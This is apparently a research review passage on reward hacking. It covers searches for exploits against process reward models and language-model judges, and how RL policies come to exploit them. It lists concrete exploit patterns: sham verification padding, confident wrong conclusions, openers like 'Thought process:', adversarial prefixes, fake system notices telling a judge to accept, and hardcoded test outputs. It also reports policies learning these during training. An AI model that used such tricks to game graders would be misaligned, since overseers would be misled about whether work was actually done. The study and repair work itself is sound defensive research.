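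Rainbow Teaming, a search by Samvelyan and colleagues for prompts that make a language model respond unsafely, had a related problem. A classifier scored how likely each response was to be unsafe, and MAP-Elites kept the prompts with the highest scores. The archive filled with prompts so unusual that the classifier mistook safe responses for unsafe ones. The researchers switched to a judge that compares responses, which Samvelyan told Dharna and colleagues was more resistant to this problem. That judge assessed success, not novelty, but a tester could try the same change by asking whether two specific exploits share a mechanism, instead of whether one exploit is new.

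Replacing the language model with a numerical distance does not avoid the objection. Peter Whidden trained an agent to play Pokémon Red and rewarded it whenever the screen differed enough from every screen it had stored. The agent left the first room, then stopped in an area of the starting town with moving water, flowers and characters, because the animations kept producing new screens. Whidden solved the problem by raising the threshold for counting a screen as new. Dharna and colleagues suggest that an agent that sees only which objects are present would not get stuck this way, but it might find another endless source of novelty at that level of description. For a language-model judge, that source could be a stream of exploits that sound different.

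Language models can also help a search find exploits that other methods miss. Klissarov and colleagues trained agents to play NetHack, a dungeon game, using a reward model that had learned from a language model what progress looks like. One task was to reach a character called the Oracle, who lives several levels down. Dharna and colleagues report that the agent succeeded 40 percent of the time, far more often than earlier methods, but without leaving the first level. It hunted and ate a yellow mold, a type of monster, which caused hallucinations that made other monsters change their appearance at every step. Often, a monster next to the agent eventually looked like the Oracle, and the program that checked for success counted the task as complete.

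Earlier algorithms tested in the same environment had not found this exploit. Klissarov and colleagues speculate that the reward model led the agent to explore more deeply and so reach rarer parts of the game. If they are right, using a language model to choose what is worth trying could help testers find such exploits. But this is one case, and the agent exploited a fixed success check, not a judge of novelty.

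An ordinary measurement, such as which levels the agent visited, would have exposed the exploit, because an agent that never leaves the first level cannot have reached the Oracle. A tester can record such measurements for every entry in the archive, even if the search does not use them as axes. If the judge classifies two exploits as different but all their measurements match, a person should check whether they are the same exploit described in two ways.

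## A grid of exploits against a process reward model

Shihab and Afrin (2026), in *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*, used MAP-Elites to collect actual reward exploits, which none of the searches guided by human or language-model judgments had to sort. The exploits targeted process reward models, which are neural networks that score each step of a solution for correctness. Developers use the scores to choose among several solutions or as a reward in training. To compare whole solutions, they first combine the step scores into one number, such as their average.

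### Edits that make a correct answer wrong

The search starts from a correct solution x and applies an edit τ, which produces the altered solution τ(x). Let S be the combined score, between 0 and 1, and let q be 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The gain of the edit is

gain = S(τ(x)) − S(x), if q(x) = 1, q(τ(x)) = 0 and the difference is positive,

and zero otherwise. An edit with a positive gain is an exploit. This is the first section's definition of hackability, applied to two solutions. If a reward model gives the correct solution 0.95 and the wrong one 0.94, the edit is not an exploit, however undeserved the 0.94 may be.

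A program checks the answers, so this archive, unlike an ordinary MAP-Elites grid, records which of its entries are exploits.

The behavior descriptor has two axes, the type of edit and the amount of it. Each has five values, which gives 25 cells:

| Type of edit | Change to the solution | Meaning of the five amounts |
|---|---|---|
| Confident conclusion | Puts in a plausible wrong answer and adds a confident conclusion | Length of the conclusion |
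| Verification padding | Adds fluent checks or restatements around the wrong answer | Number of added checks |
| Authoritative wrapper | Surrounds the wrong answer with formal mathematical language | Density of that language |
| Nearby overwrite | Changes the final number to a nearby wrong one and leaves the rest | Size of the change |
| Repeated assertion | States the wrong answer several times | Number of repetitions |

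These axes describe what the attacker does to the text. They do not describe how the reward model responds, or why the score rises.

### Results with averages and minimums

Shihab and Afrin mainly attacked Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, an open model from Alibaba. They sampled 120 solutions to grade-school word problems from the GSM8K dataset and attacked the 107 whose answers passed their check. For each solution they tried 45 edits, five to start the search and 40 mutations. They ran the search once with the average of the step scores as S and once with the minimum. They also attacked the same model on harder problems from MATH-500, and a second model, RLHFlow, on GSM8K.

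| Model and problems | Exploits, average score | Exploits, minimum score | Cells with an exploit, average score | Largest gain, average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, GSM8K | 44 | 1 | 10 of 25 | 0.294 |
| Qwen, MATH-500 | 41 | 19 | 8 of 25 | 0.232 |
| RLHFlow, GSM8K | 645 | 675 | 25 of 25 | 0.005 |

With the minimum, the Qwen model had only one exploit on GSM8K. On MATH-500 it still had 19, but the largest gain was 0.020, less than a tenth of the gain with averaging.

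The number of exploits means little without the size of their gains. Every cell of RLHFlow's grid held an exploit, but its largest gain was almost 60 times smaller than Qwen's. The count includes any positive difference. On GSM8K, the Qwen model's 44 exploits affected 18 of the 107 problems. Counting only gains above 0.05 leaves nine problems, and counting only those above 0.1 leaves four.

### The arithmetic of padding

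Shihab and Afrin explain the contrast between averages and minimums with a short formula. Suppose a solution has k steps with an average score of r̄, and an edit appends m steps with an average score of ū. The new average is (k·r̄ + m·ū) / (k + m), so the score changes by

m / (k + m) × (ū − r̄).

Adding steps raises the average score exactly when the new steps score higher on average than the existing ones, but it cannot raise the minimum, because the lowest-scoring step is still there.

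Suppose a correct solution has four steps that score 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.8. Its average is 0.70 and its minimum is 0.5. Appending four checks that score 0.95 each raises the average by 4/8 × (0.95 − 0.70) = 0.125.

An exploit also has to make the answer wrong, which usually costs something. Suppose that changing the last step to a wrong answer lowers that step's score from 0.8 to 0.4. The padding then has to make up for the loss:

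| Added checks | New average | Change from 0.70 | New minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | −0.100 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 0.670 | −0.030 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.717 | +0.017 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 0.775 | +0.075 | 0.4 |
| 8 | 0.833 | +0.133 | 0.4 |

Two checks are enough to turn a losing edit into an exploit. Adding more cannot raise the gain to 0.25, because the average cannot exceed 0.95.

The formula also implies that padding can raise the average more when a correct solution starts with a lower score. Scores cannot exceed 1, so the solution that gained 0.294 must have started at 0.706 or lower, even though it was correct. A correct solution that averages 0.97 can gain at most 0.03, which may be why most of the 107 problems had no exploit.

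An edit can still raise the minimum if it rewrites the lowest-scoring step instead of adding to the end. In the example, replacing the step that scored 0.5 with a smoother one could do this, provided the wrong answer also scored above 0.5. The single exploit against the minimum on GSM8K may have worked this way.

How much the flaw matters in practice depends on how people combine the step scores. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) introduced the Qwen model in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* and ranked solutions by the product of the scores. Appending steps cannot raise a product either, since no step score exceeds 1. The gain of 0.294 should therefore concern users who average the scores, but it does not measure the model as its developers tested it.

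### A control with innocuous edits

Shihab and Afrin changed their interpretation of the results after running a control. They had first thought, as the labels on the grid suggest, that deception fools the model through false confidence, sham verification or a tone of authority.

The control used five edits with no deceptive justification. Three only damaged the solution, by altering an intermediate number, dropping a step, or swapping the numbers in a calculation. The other two added padding, either empty filler or a restatement of the goal. Every edit also added 2 to the final number, making the answer wrong. With the same number of attempts and averaged scores, the search found 47 exploits, all from the two padding edits.

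Deception was therefore unnecessary. A grid labeled by technique would put filler and restated goals in separate rows, but both work by adding steps that score above the average. Using the minimum step score instead of the average would stop both. If we count exploits as the same when a single repair would stop them, labeling by technique splits one exploit into several.

The same labels can also merge different exploits. Suppose two exploits are both labeled "confident conclusion", but one raises its score by adding steps and the other by rewriting the lowest-scoring step. If they have the same length, they share a cell, and MAP-Elites keeps only the one with the larger gain. Switching to the minimum step score would stop the first exploit but might not stop the second.

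The wording of the padding still affects how the added steps score. When Shihab and Afrin reworded their original templates, exploits appeared on only 2 of 54 problems, compared with 8 for the original wording. Padding can also do less harm to other models. *EST-PRM* (Shihab, Afrin and colleagues, 2026) inserted neutral filler into solutions and scored them with another model, Math-Shepherd. The correlation between score and correctness fell by only 0.012, compared with 0.128 for redundant restatements.

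The padding row came from that earlier work. Shihab and colleagues had added redundant steps to solutions without changing the answers, and the Qwen model's score rose by more than 10 percent for 47.6 percent of the solutions, the highest rate among five process reward models. They had also derived the same formula for the average. Shihab and Afrin used edits from that study as starting points for their grid. Their search usefully confirmed that a known weakness could make a wrong solution outscore a correct one, but it is not evidence that MAP-Elites discovers flaws nobody suspected.

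A tester who knew the formula could choose better axes, such as the number of added steps and the difference between their average score and that of the original steps. Four repeated assertions and four sham checks with the same scores would then share a cell. But a tester could choose these axes only after understanding the flaw.

Another option is to describe the tested model's reaction. *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) searches for simulated environments in which a robot's control model often fails. The search varies 25 numbers, such as object positions, lighting and camera angle, but takes its axes from the activity inside the control model just before it chooses its first action. Principal component analysis reduces this activity to two numbers, which place each environment on a grid of 100 by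 100 cells.

A tester could record a process reward model's internal activity in the same way, after the last step of each edited solution. Different kinds of padding might fall in nearby cells if the model processes them alike. But the activity would also reflect the subject of the problem, so the same trick might fall in two distant cells when applied to a problem about apples and a problem about trains. The robot study covers failures at ordinary tasks, so it does not show whether such axes separate reward exploits.

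### Ten cells and one type of edit

Two of Shihab and Afrin's results seem to conflict. Their 107-problem search found exploits in ten cells. Each type of edit has only five cells, so at least two types must have produced exploits. But in a later experiment on repairing the model, all 20 exploits they collected for training were verification padding, and they describe every exploit in that experiment the same way.

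The explanation is that the figures cover different problems. The repair experiment used 53 of the 107 problems to collect exploits and the other 54 for evaluation. The 20 exploits came from the first group, the training half. On the 54 evaluation problems, MAP-Elites again found exploits in ten cells, or 40 percent of the grid, so more than one type of edit must have worked there. The statement about a single type therefore holds only for the training half.

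The paper does not list the ten filled cells. Confident conclusions, authoritative wrappers and repeated assertions probably filled the others, because the text they add can include high-scoring steps. If so, the ten cells contain the same mechanism under different names. A nearby overwrite adds no steps, so an exploit in that row would suggest a second mechanism. Some cells may contain negligible exploits, since any positive gain fills a cell.

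The labels also caused a practical problem. Shihab and Afrin had planned to hold one type of edit out of the training data and test whether the repair also stopped that type. They held out verification padding, but no other type had produced an exploit in the training half, so they had nothing to train on and could not run the test.

The Qwen model's exploits on GSM8K can therefore be counted in several ways. There are 44 successful edits, 18 affected problems, ten occupied cells and possibly one mechanism. A developer repairing the model needs to know the number of mechanisms, which the archive does not show.

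### Three kinds of coverage

Shihab and Afrin separate three quantities that a tester might report as coverage. Each is a number of cells divided by the total M:

- Visitation coverage counts cells in which the search tried at least one valid edit.
- Exploit coverage counts cells in which it found an exploit.
- Robustness coverage counts cells in which, after a repair, someone has established an upper limit on the gain of every possible attack.

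The first two can differ widely. In an early run on 67 solutions with averaged scores, the search filled about 18 of the 25 cells per solution when any edit counted, but it found exploits in only four cells overall.

High visitation coverage with no exploits can result from a measurement failure. Shihab and Afrin got this result with a third model, Skywork-o1, because their program could not read its step scores and recorded them all as zero, so no edit could raise them. They excluded the run, but a report that gave only coverage would have made the model look perfectly robust.

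Robustness coverage is the hardest to obtain. If a search finds a gain of 0.1 in a cell, the worst attack there gains at least 0.1 and may gain more. If a new search after a repair finds nothing, that is evidence of improvement, but an untried wording in the same cell could still work.

### The worst remaining cell

Shihab and Afrin prove that repairing 96 percent of the cells does not necessarily remove 96 percent of the danger, even if every repair is perfect.

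A cell's severity is the largest gain available in it. If every cell starts with the same severity g and a repair reduces it to zero in all but one, the worst attack is as strong as before. This is true for any number of cells, so no formula that uses only the fraction of cells repaired can guarantee a weaker worst attack.

The fraction does limit the average. Suppose a repair limits severity to ε in a fraction ρ of the cells, and severity elsewhere is at most U. Then the average severity is at most

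ρ·ε + (1 − ρ)·U,

while the worst is limited only by the larger of ε and U. If 24 of 25 cells have a limit of 0.02 and the last has one of 0.294, the average is at most 0.96 × 0.02 + 0.04 × 0.294 ≈ 0.031, but the worst attack could still gain 0.294. Here U has to describe the unrepaired cells after training, because training on some exploits can make others worse.

A search on an artificial 24-by-24 grid illustrates the difference. Shihab and Afrin gave each cell a known severity, with a few dangerous regions and many nearly harmless ones, and scaled the values so that the highest was 1. MAP-Elites then explored the grid, and a simulated repair lowered the severity of every cell the search had reached to 0.0167.

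| Cells reached and repaired | Worst remaining severity |
|---|---|
| 29% | 1.000 |
| 55% | 0.954 |
| 82% | 0.954 |
| 96% | 0.616 |
| 99.8% | 0.149 |
| 100% | 0.017 |

Between 55 and 82 percent, the search repaired more than 150 cells without improving the worst case. At 96 percent, the worst severity was almost 11 times the value of about 0.057 (0.04 + 0.017) that the tempting rule would predict. At 99.8 percent, one cell was left, with a severity of 0.149.

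This test used no reward model, and its outcome follows from how the researchers built it. It checks the arithmetic and shows how uneven progress can be. A real repair is less precise, since training a network does not lower one cell to a chosen value without affecting its neighbors.

### A distance between whole attacks

A guarantee about the worst case needs information about the attacks that nobody tried. Shihab and Afrin show that two additions are enough. The first is a distance d between complete attacks, including both the problem and the edited text. The second is a limit L on how fast the gain can change with distance, so that two attacks a distance d apart differ in gain by at most L·d. (Mathematicians call such a function L-Lipschitz.)

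Suppose a tester has checked a finite set of attacks after a repair and each gains at most ε. The covering radius r is the greatest distance from any possible attack to the nearest checked one. Then no attack can gain more than

ε + L·r.

The proof is that any attack lies within r of a checked attack that gains at most ε, and the gain can grow by at most L·r over that distance.

To see what the bound would require, Shihab and Afrin calculated it with numbers from the Qwen grid, ε = 0.02 and L = 0.46. They set the distance between two cells to 1 if the types of edit differ, plus 0.25 for each level of difference in amount. With the 5, 10, 15 or 20 most severe cells checked, the covering radius stayed at 1, so the bound stayed at 0.02 + 0.46 = 0.48. It dropped to 0.02 only when all 25 cells were checked. The choice of cells also matters. Checking the second and fourth amounts for every type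 of edit takes only ten cells but puts every cell within 0.25 of a checked one, which lowers the bound to 0.02 + 0.46 × 0.25 = 0.135.

Shihab and Afrin make clear that none of these figures is a guarantee. This distance treats all attacks in one cell as identical, so it ignores differences in problem and wording. The value of L is the steepest change they observed, and an untested pair of attacks could show a steeper one. For a true bound of 0.05 with the same ε and L, every possible attack would have to lie within 0.065 of a checked one, using a distance that compares whole texts. Nobody has such a distance for process reward models, and L would be very large if changing one word made the score jump.

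Attacks outside the grid are a more basic obstacle. Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, trained a small language model on competition problems, using the Qwen model's minimum step score as the only reward. Within 100 training steps, the reward reached its maximum of 1.0 and accuracy fell to zero. The trained model answered every problem with the same sentence, "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." This counts as a single step with no error, so it gets a perfect score. Averaging the step scores instead of taking the minimum would not help, because the two are equal when there is only one step.

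This exploit fits none of the five edit types. Shihab and Afrin's rules would have rejected it even if a mutation had produced it, because they treat an edited solution without a readable final answer as a failed attempt. A tester could admit such cases by counting a missing answer as wrong.

Tiwari and colleagues had earlier tried to raise the same minimum by inserting strings of up to 100 optimized tokens into flawed solutions. The highest score they reached was 0.437, below the 0.658 scored without any insertion. The minimum looked resistant to their attack, but an exploit that emerged on its own during training did raise it.

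### Random edits and exhaustive search

An exhaustive pass through the cells filled more of this grid than MAP-Elites in two comparisons. In the first, with 45 attempts per problem, the exhaustive pass and random edits each found exploits in 12 cells (0.48 of the grid), compared with ten (0.40) for MAP-Elites and three for a search that sought only the largest gain. In the second, on the 54 evaluation problems, exhaustive search again reached 0.48, while random edits and MAP-Elites tied at 0.40.

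The grid is too small to need a search. With 25 cells and 45 attempts, a program can try every cell once and have 20 attempts left. MAP-Elites uses many of its attempts to mutate entries it already has, which helps only when good solutions are hard to reach directly.

The archive had no advantage as training data either. Shihab and Afrin fine-tuned the Qwen model to score each wrong version at least 0.10 below its correct original, while keeping its scores on ordinary solutions roughly the same. They then attacked the 54 evaluation problems again with a fresh search. The ranges cover three training runs for the archive and two for the other attack sets:

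| Source of training examples | Problems with an exploit (of 54) | Average gain per problem |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 8 | 0.021 |
| MAP-Elites archive | 2–4 | 0.006–0.009 |
| Random edits | 2 | 0.004–0.005 |
| Exhaustive search | 2 | 0.004–0.005 |
| Strongest attacks only | 2 | 0.005 |
| Correct solutions only | 8 | 0.021 |

Training on exploits helped, regardless of their source. Training on those from the archive reduced the largest gain from 0.333 to between 0.177 and 0.212, so some strong attacks still worked. The model became better at ranking correct solutions above corrupted ones, but its scores became less accurate as estimates of the probability that a solution was correct.

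These results count against using MAP-Elites on such a small grid. They are weaker evidence about the value of varied exploits, because the archive's training examples were all verification padding, so training on the strongest attacks should work just as well. A fair test would need a model with several flaws that require different repairs. Shihab and Afrin accept the comparison and claim only that the archive is a useful record for an audit. Its usefulness depends on labels that describe the flaws correctly, and these labels did not.

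### Categories from mechanisms tested by rewriting

RewardExplainer, a system by He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, derives its categories from the reward model's behavior. It works on reward models that give a whole response one score. For a pair of responses to the same prompt, it proposes mechanisms in plain language, each naming one feature that might explain why the first response scored higher. It then tests each mechanism in two directions:

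1. A language model adds the feature to the lower-scoring response and changes as little else as possible. The score should rise.
2. The language model removes the feature from the higher-scoring response. The score should fall.

A mechanism passes only if both scores change in the expected direction. One prompt in the study was a question about why cattle can fly, and the proposed mechanism was that the better response answers directly before giving context. Adding "No—cattle cannot fly" to the start of the weaker response raised its score from 0.297 to 3.031. Removing the direct answer from the stronger response lowered its score from 7.062 to 5.750.

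The researchers first trained the explainer on mechanisms written by GPT-4o, then trained it to prefer mechanisms that had passed the test over ones that had not. Across three reward models, 38 to 48 percent of its proposals passed in both directions, compared with 35 to 38 percent for GPT-4o and 19 to 23 percent for a method that chooses from a fixed list of attributes. Most of the trained explainer's proposals still failed, so a tester should keep only the mechanisms that pass.

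Passing is also fairly weak evidence because any change in the right direction counts, however small, as in the Qwen study's strict count of exploits. If irrelevant rewrites raised or lowered the score at random, a quarter of them would pass both tests by chance. Requiring a minimum change, or repeating the test on several response pairs, would make the result more convincing.

To find possible exploits, He and colleagues took 50 response pairs scored by a reward model called RM-Mistral-7B. They kept a mechanism only if it passed both tests and the reward model had preferred the response that people liked less. A language model then merged the remaining mechanisms into six categories:

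- padding with redundant explanation
- polished or prestigious language
- repeating the user's own context
- adding related topics nobody asked about
- more assertive wording
- precise statements of uncertainty

Padding and assertive wording resemble two rows of Shihab and Afrin's grid, but here no designer had to list them beforehand. Each category also comes with evidence that the feature changed the score, which a label for the attacker's technique does not provide.

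Several categories may still share one mechanism. In the researchers' examples, padding, repeated context, extra topics and statements of uncertainty all make the response longer. If the reward model favors length, all four would pass the test for the same reason. The rewriting model has instructions to preserve length as far as possible, but adding a topic almost always adds words. A control like Shihab and Afrin's would help, with neutral filler of the same length in place of the feature. If the filler raises the score just as much, length explains the gain.

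The merging step has a similar weakness, because it groups mechanisms by their descriptions. In a separate analysis of 100 response pairs, He and colleagues clustered the descriptions by embedding similarity, and language models summarized and consolidated the clusters into 15 general mechanisms. Similar descriptions can refer to different causes, and the same cause can be described in different ways. Rewriting tests the individual mechanisms but not whether the merged groups are right.

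He and colleagues also retrained the reward models on pairs in which the worse response had one of the discovered features. RM-Mistral-7B's score on a reward-hacking benchmark rose from 70.2 to 78.7. Training on the same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2, so most of the improvement did not depend on the categories. Each model's training data combined all of its categories, so it is unclear whether the categories need separate repairs. Training against one category at a time and measuring the rest would show which ones share a cause.

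The same two-way test could sort the exploits in the Qwen grid. In the worked example, the wrong solution with four sham checks averages 0.775, which is 0.075 above the correct original. Removing the checks but keeping the wrong answer lowers the average to 0.60, while replacing them with four neutral steps that score 0.93 each gives 0.765, still 0.065 above the original. The gain therefore depends on the added steps, but not on whether they look like verification. Exploits that respond to both changes in this way belong together, whichever row of the grid they came from. An exploit that keeps its gain without the added steps works differently, and switching from the average to the minimum step score may not stop it.

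## Testing loophole categories by training against language-model judges

Rewriting an exploit can show why a reward model accepts it, but not whether a model would produce it during training. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tested the latter in *Which Loopholes Get Found*, using language-model judges that grade math answers. They sorted degenerate answers into 14 categories and measured how often each judge accepted them. They then trained a policy with the judge's verdict as its only reward to see which category it would exploit first.

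### Fourteen categories of degenerate answer

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) defined thirteen of the categories in *From Accuracy to Robustness*. They trained a math model against R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B, a judge they had fine-tuned to compare answers with a reference solution. After about 450 steps, the judge's rewards rose sharply while the math model's real accuracy fell. The math model had begun to answer with a single symbol or long strings of random characters. Huang and colleagues made a category for each of these two exploits and designed the other 11 by hand.

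The fourteenth category, reasoning openers, comes from *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025). It also began with a failed training run, in which the policy stopped solving problems and wrote only phrases that usually introduce a solution.

| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Empty symbols | "{" |
| Gibberish | 1,000 random characters |
| Reasoning opener | "Thought process:" |
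| Adversarial prefix | "After analyzing this problem with my advanced algorithms, the answer is correct." |
| Answer explanation | "Correct. This can be proven by applying the following theorems" |
| System-prompt mimicry | A fake system notice that tells the judge to accept |

The other eight are single words such as "True", repeated phrases, planted verdicts, instructions to the judge, claims of correctness in another language, and verdicts in HTML, LaTeX or look-alike letters.

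Rule-based detectors assign an answer to a category only if that category's pattern dominates the answer. An answer with a filled-in answer box, or with real mathematical work (at least three digits or two mathematical expressions), belongs to no category. The detectors check wrappers before contents, so a planted verdict inside HTML tags counts as HTML. They gave the expected label to all 6,123 probe answers and flagged none of 12,500 reference solutions. They also matched the annotators' labels on 150 outputs from the training runs.

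### Production rate times acceptance rate

Lyu and colleagues trained the policy with GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which samples several answers to each problem and reinforces those that earn more than the group's average. Each step used 32 problems with eight answers each, or 256 answers. Training can reinforce a pattern only if the policy writes it and the judge accepts it. If p is the share of answers in which the policy produces the pattern, and a is the share of problems on which the judge wrongly accepts it, the expected number of rewarded exploits per step is

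exposure = 256 · p · a.

In one run, the judge accepted the answer explanation on 90 percent of problems and the adversarial prefix on only 61 percent. But the policy wrote the explanation in 0.59 percent of its answers and the prefix in 2.13 percent:

- Answer explanation: 256 × 0.0059 × 0.90 ≈ 1.4 rewards per step
- Adversarial prefix: 256 × 0.0213 × 0.61 ≈ 3.3 rewards per step

The prefix had the higher exposure, and the policy exploited it first, at step 60.

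### Seeding the patterns

The policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, almost never wrote such answers by itself. Only 19 of its 174,760 sampled answers fell into any of the 14 categories, so even a judge that accepted all 19 would have rewarded fewer than 0.03 such answers per step. The researchers therefore fine-tuned the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers after replacing some of them with the patterns.

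The researchers divided the categories into three groups and seeded them at 0.3, 1.2 and 4.0 percent of the examples per pattern. They rotated these doses across three versions of the policy, so each pattern appeared once at each dose. A pattern's production rate changed while its acceptance rate stayed the same, which let the researchers separate the effects of the two.

The 36 main runs lasted 300 steps each:

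- 24 runs combined four judges, three versions of the policy, and a set of hard or easy problems.
- Nine runs tested three more judges on the hard problems.
- Three control runs used a policy without seeded patterns.

Every ten steps, the policy answered 100 separate problems twice. Lyu and colleagues counted a pattern as exploited once the rate of wrong but accepted answers of that type had risen by at least five percentage points in two consecutive tests.

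### Predictions and results

The policy exploited at least one pattern in 12 of the 36 main runs. Ten more runs tested predictions the researchers had recorded before training. In four, a rule rejected one pattern, as a patch would. In the other six, the researchers seeded only two patterns, which together made up 3 to 3.8 percent of the examples. They chose these patterns so that exposure disagreed with one of its two factors.

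The table shows how often each measure correctly identified the first exploited pattern:

| Measure | Main runs with exploitation (12) | Runs with one pattern blocked (4) | Runs with two seeded patterns (6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 | 3 | 6 |
| Acceptance rate alone | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Production rate alone | 2 | 2 | 4 |

In five of the 12 main runs, the first exploited pattern had neither the highest acceptance rate nor the highest production rate. These 12 runs are not fully independent, because they started from only three versions of the policy. The two-pattern runs are stronger evidence in this respect, since each had its own starting policy. But the researchers trained only policies for which exposure gave a clear prediction, and dropped one pair of patterns because its order was too uncertain. The test therefore doesn't show how well exposure separates patterns that are nearly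 tied.

Higher exposure also led to earlier exploitation, roughly in inverse proportion. In the main runs, the first exploited patterns had collected between 234 and 804 rewards by the time they were exploited. In all six two-pattern runs, exploitation occurred within the predicted range of steps, though earlier than the center of that range.

Acceptance rates alone were still useful for ruling patterns out. In the 24 runs with the original four judges, a randomly chosen exploited pattern had a higher exposure score than a randomly chosen unexploited one 97.4 percent of the time, and a higher acceptance rate 93.7 percent of the time. The judge xVerify-0.5B-I accepted no pattern on more than 0.4 percent of problems, and the policy never exploited that judge.

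The results may also explain why the policy in Huang and colleagues' work exploited their fine-tuned judge in training but not the original model, which had also accepted many degenerate answers in their probes. They suspected that the policy was too weak to exploit the original. In Lyu and colleagues' runs on hard problems, the policy exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original in one, the only run in which a pattern's exposure to the original judge was high enough.

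### Hard problems

All the exploitation in the main runs occurred on hard problems, which the untrained policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts. On easy problems, which it had solved five to seven times, patterns with exposures as high as 9.4 did not spread.

GRPO rewards an answer relative to its group. If the judge accepts a share q of a group of eight, each accepted answer receives an advantage (the weight that determines how strongly training reinforces it) of

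√(7(1 − q) / 8q).

An accepted answer's advantage is about 1.6 when two answers are accepted and about 0.5 when six are. An exploit on a hard problem is often one of few accepted answers, so training reinforces it strongly. On an easy problem, many correct answers are also accepted, so training reinforces the exploit less. If the judge accepts a pattern less often than the policy's ordinary answers, producing it lowers the expected reward.

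This also accounts for the wrong prediction in one of the blocked runs. Exposure favored system-prompt mimicry, which was accepted 30 percent of the time, but the judge already accepted 26 percent of the policy's starting answers, so the pattern offered almost no advantage and did not spread. The hard and easy problems came partly from different sources, so difficulty may not explain the whole difference between the two sets.

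*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect in a task where models explain access-control decisions and a program can calculate which facts mattered. One verifier checked only the decision and ranked good and bad explanations no better than chance. The policy did not exploit it, because nearly every answer earned full marks and 137 of 150 training steps therefore gave no learning signal. The policy did exploit another verifier, which made fewer ranking errors but did not penalize irrelevant facts. It learned to pad its explanations with such facts, and its true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667.

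### Later takeovers

Exposure at the start of training predicts which exploit appears first, but not necessarily which one remains at the end. In six runs, the policy later exploited another pattern, and in each run the judge accepted it more often than the first.

In one run with two patterns, the judge accepted "{" on 69 percent of problems and "Thought process:" on 86 percent. The policy wrote "{" more often at the start and exploited it by step 40. Once most answers in each group were "{", the average acceptance rate approached 69 percent, so "Thought process:" earned an above-average reward. The policy exploited "Thought process:" by step 50 and had switched to it by the end of the run.

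A pattern can take over this way only if the policy still produces it. In the worked example above, the answer explanation had the higher acceptance rate, but it disappeared from the policy's answers before it could replace the adversarial prefix.

### Different exploits in one category

Lyu and colleagues measured acceptance of the exact strings they had seeded, because a string's rate could differ from its category's mean by as much as 67 percentage points. In Zhao and colleagues' results, rates varied widely within a category. Among reasoning openers, the judge General-Verifier accepted "Thought process:" 55.2 percent of the time on one set of math problems and "Solution" only 0.6 percent. Among symbols, it accepted a blank space 66.8 percent of the time and a comma 1.6 percent.

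Suppose a tester averages the two openers' rates to get 27.9 percent, and the policy writes an opener in 4 percent of its answers. The estimated exposure is then 256 × 0.04 × 0.279 ≈ 2.9. The true value is about 0.06 if the opener is always "Solution", which makes exploitation unlikely, but about 5.7 if it is always "Thought process:". A category's exposure should therefore be the sum of its strings' exposures. In Lyu and colleagues' data, however, using category means made the predictions only slightly worse.

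Keeping only the most severe exploit in each cell, as MAP-Elites does, can also discard the one that training would reach first. Zhao and colleagues found that Claude 4 accepted "Let's solve this problem step by step." on 44.5 percent of the same problems and "Solution" on 32.2 percent. If the score is the acceptance rate, the archive keeps the full sentence and drops "Solution". But if a policy writes the sentence in 1 percent of its answers and "Solution" in 3 percent, their exposures are about 1.1 and 2.5, so training would probably reach "Solution" first.

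A tester could store both the most accepted and the most exposed string in each cell. The most accepted string is worth keeping even if it is not the most exposed, because it may become dominant later. Production rate would make a poor axis because it depends on the policy as well as the exploit, so the same string would move to another cell whenever the policy changed.

The categories also do not determine how many repairs a judge needs. When Lyu and colleagues blocked the first exploited pattern by rule, the policy exploited another one only 10 or 20 steps later than in the original run. By that test, the categories are separate exploits. Zhao and colleagues instead reduced exploits in two categories with one repair, retraining a judge with 20,000 opening sentences labelled as wrong answers. On a set of general reasoning questions, the retrained judge accepted "Thought process:" 2.0 percent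 of the time and a blank space 0.1 percent of the time, compared with 10.9 and 11.5 percent for a judge trained without those sentences.

### Exploits that a stronger policy could reach

A search can insert any text, so it may find severe exploits that a policy never writes. Shihab and Afrin's archive has this limitation, because a program made the edits and nobody measured how often a policy would produce them. Training can also produce exploits that a search does not cover, such as the single sentence that earned a perfect score in Tiwari and colleagues' experiment.

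Lyu and colleagues' evidence comes from one policy with 1.5 billion parameters, 300 training steps, and math problems with whole-number answers. They also fixed the 14 categories in advance. Suppose a policy learned to put several possible answers in the answer box and the judge accepted any list containing the right one. The detectors would not assign these answers to any category, so the study would not count the exploit. A tester should track the total share of wrong answers that the judge accepts and inspect any that the detectors leave unassigned.

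A stronger policy or a larger training run may also produce degenerate answers at a different rate. Huang and colleagues' policy had 7 billion parameters and produced 8,192 answers per step, 32 times as many as in Lyu and colleagues' runs. If it produced degenerate answers at the smaller policy's natural rate and the judge accepted all of them, they would earn about 0.9 rewards per step, or about 400 in total by step 450. The comparison is rough, because the larger policy probably had a different rate and each answer has less influence in a larger batch, but it shows how an exploit too rare to matter in a small experiment could emerge without seeding in a larger one.

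The model family matters too. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, Qwen models learned to exploit coding problems very slowly unless the researchers asked them to look for exploits. After fine-tuning, GPT-OSS models extended the behavior to new problems much more readily than Qwen 3 models did.

However, in 325 training runs on coding problems, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) found in *SimHack* that some policies that exploited the reward more often at the start took longer to reach the point of exploiting it in half their answers. The order of the problems and the learning rate also affected the timing, and sampling more answers per problem could make exploitation happen sooner.

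In one of their environments, a program could earn full reward by passing a few visible tests. Among the wrong programs that passed, ordinary faulty attempts were at first more common than programs that hardcoded the expected outputs, but hardcoding eventually dominated. This may be because most faulty attempts fail the tests, so the policy gains little by writing more of them, while hardcoding works on many problems. A single category for all wrong programs that pass would hide the growth of hardcoding.

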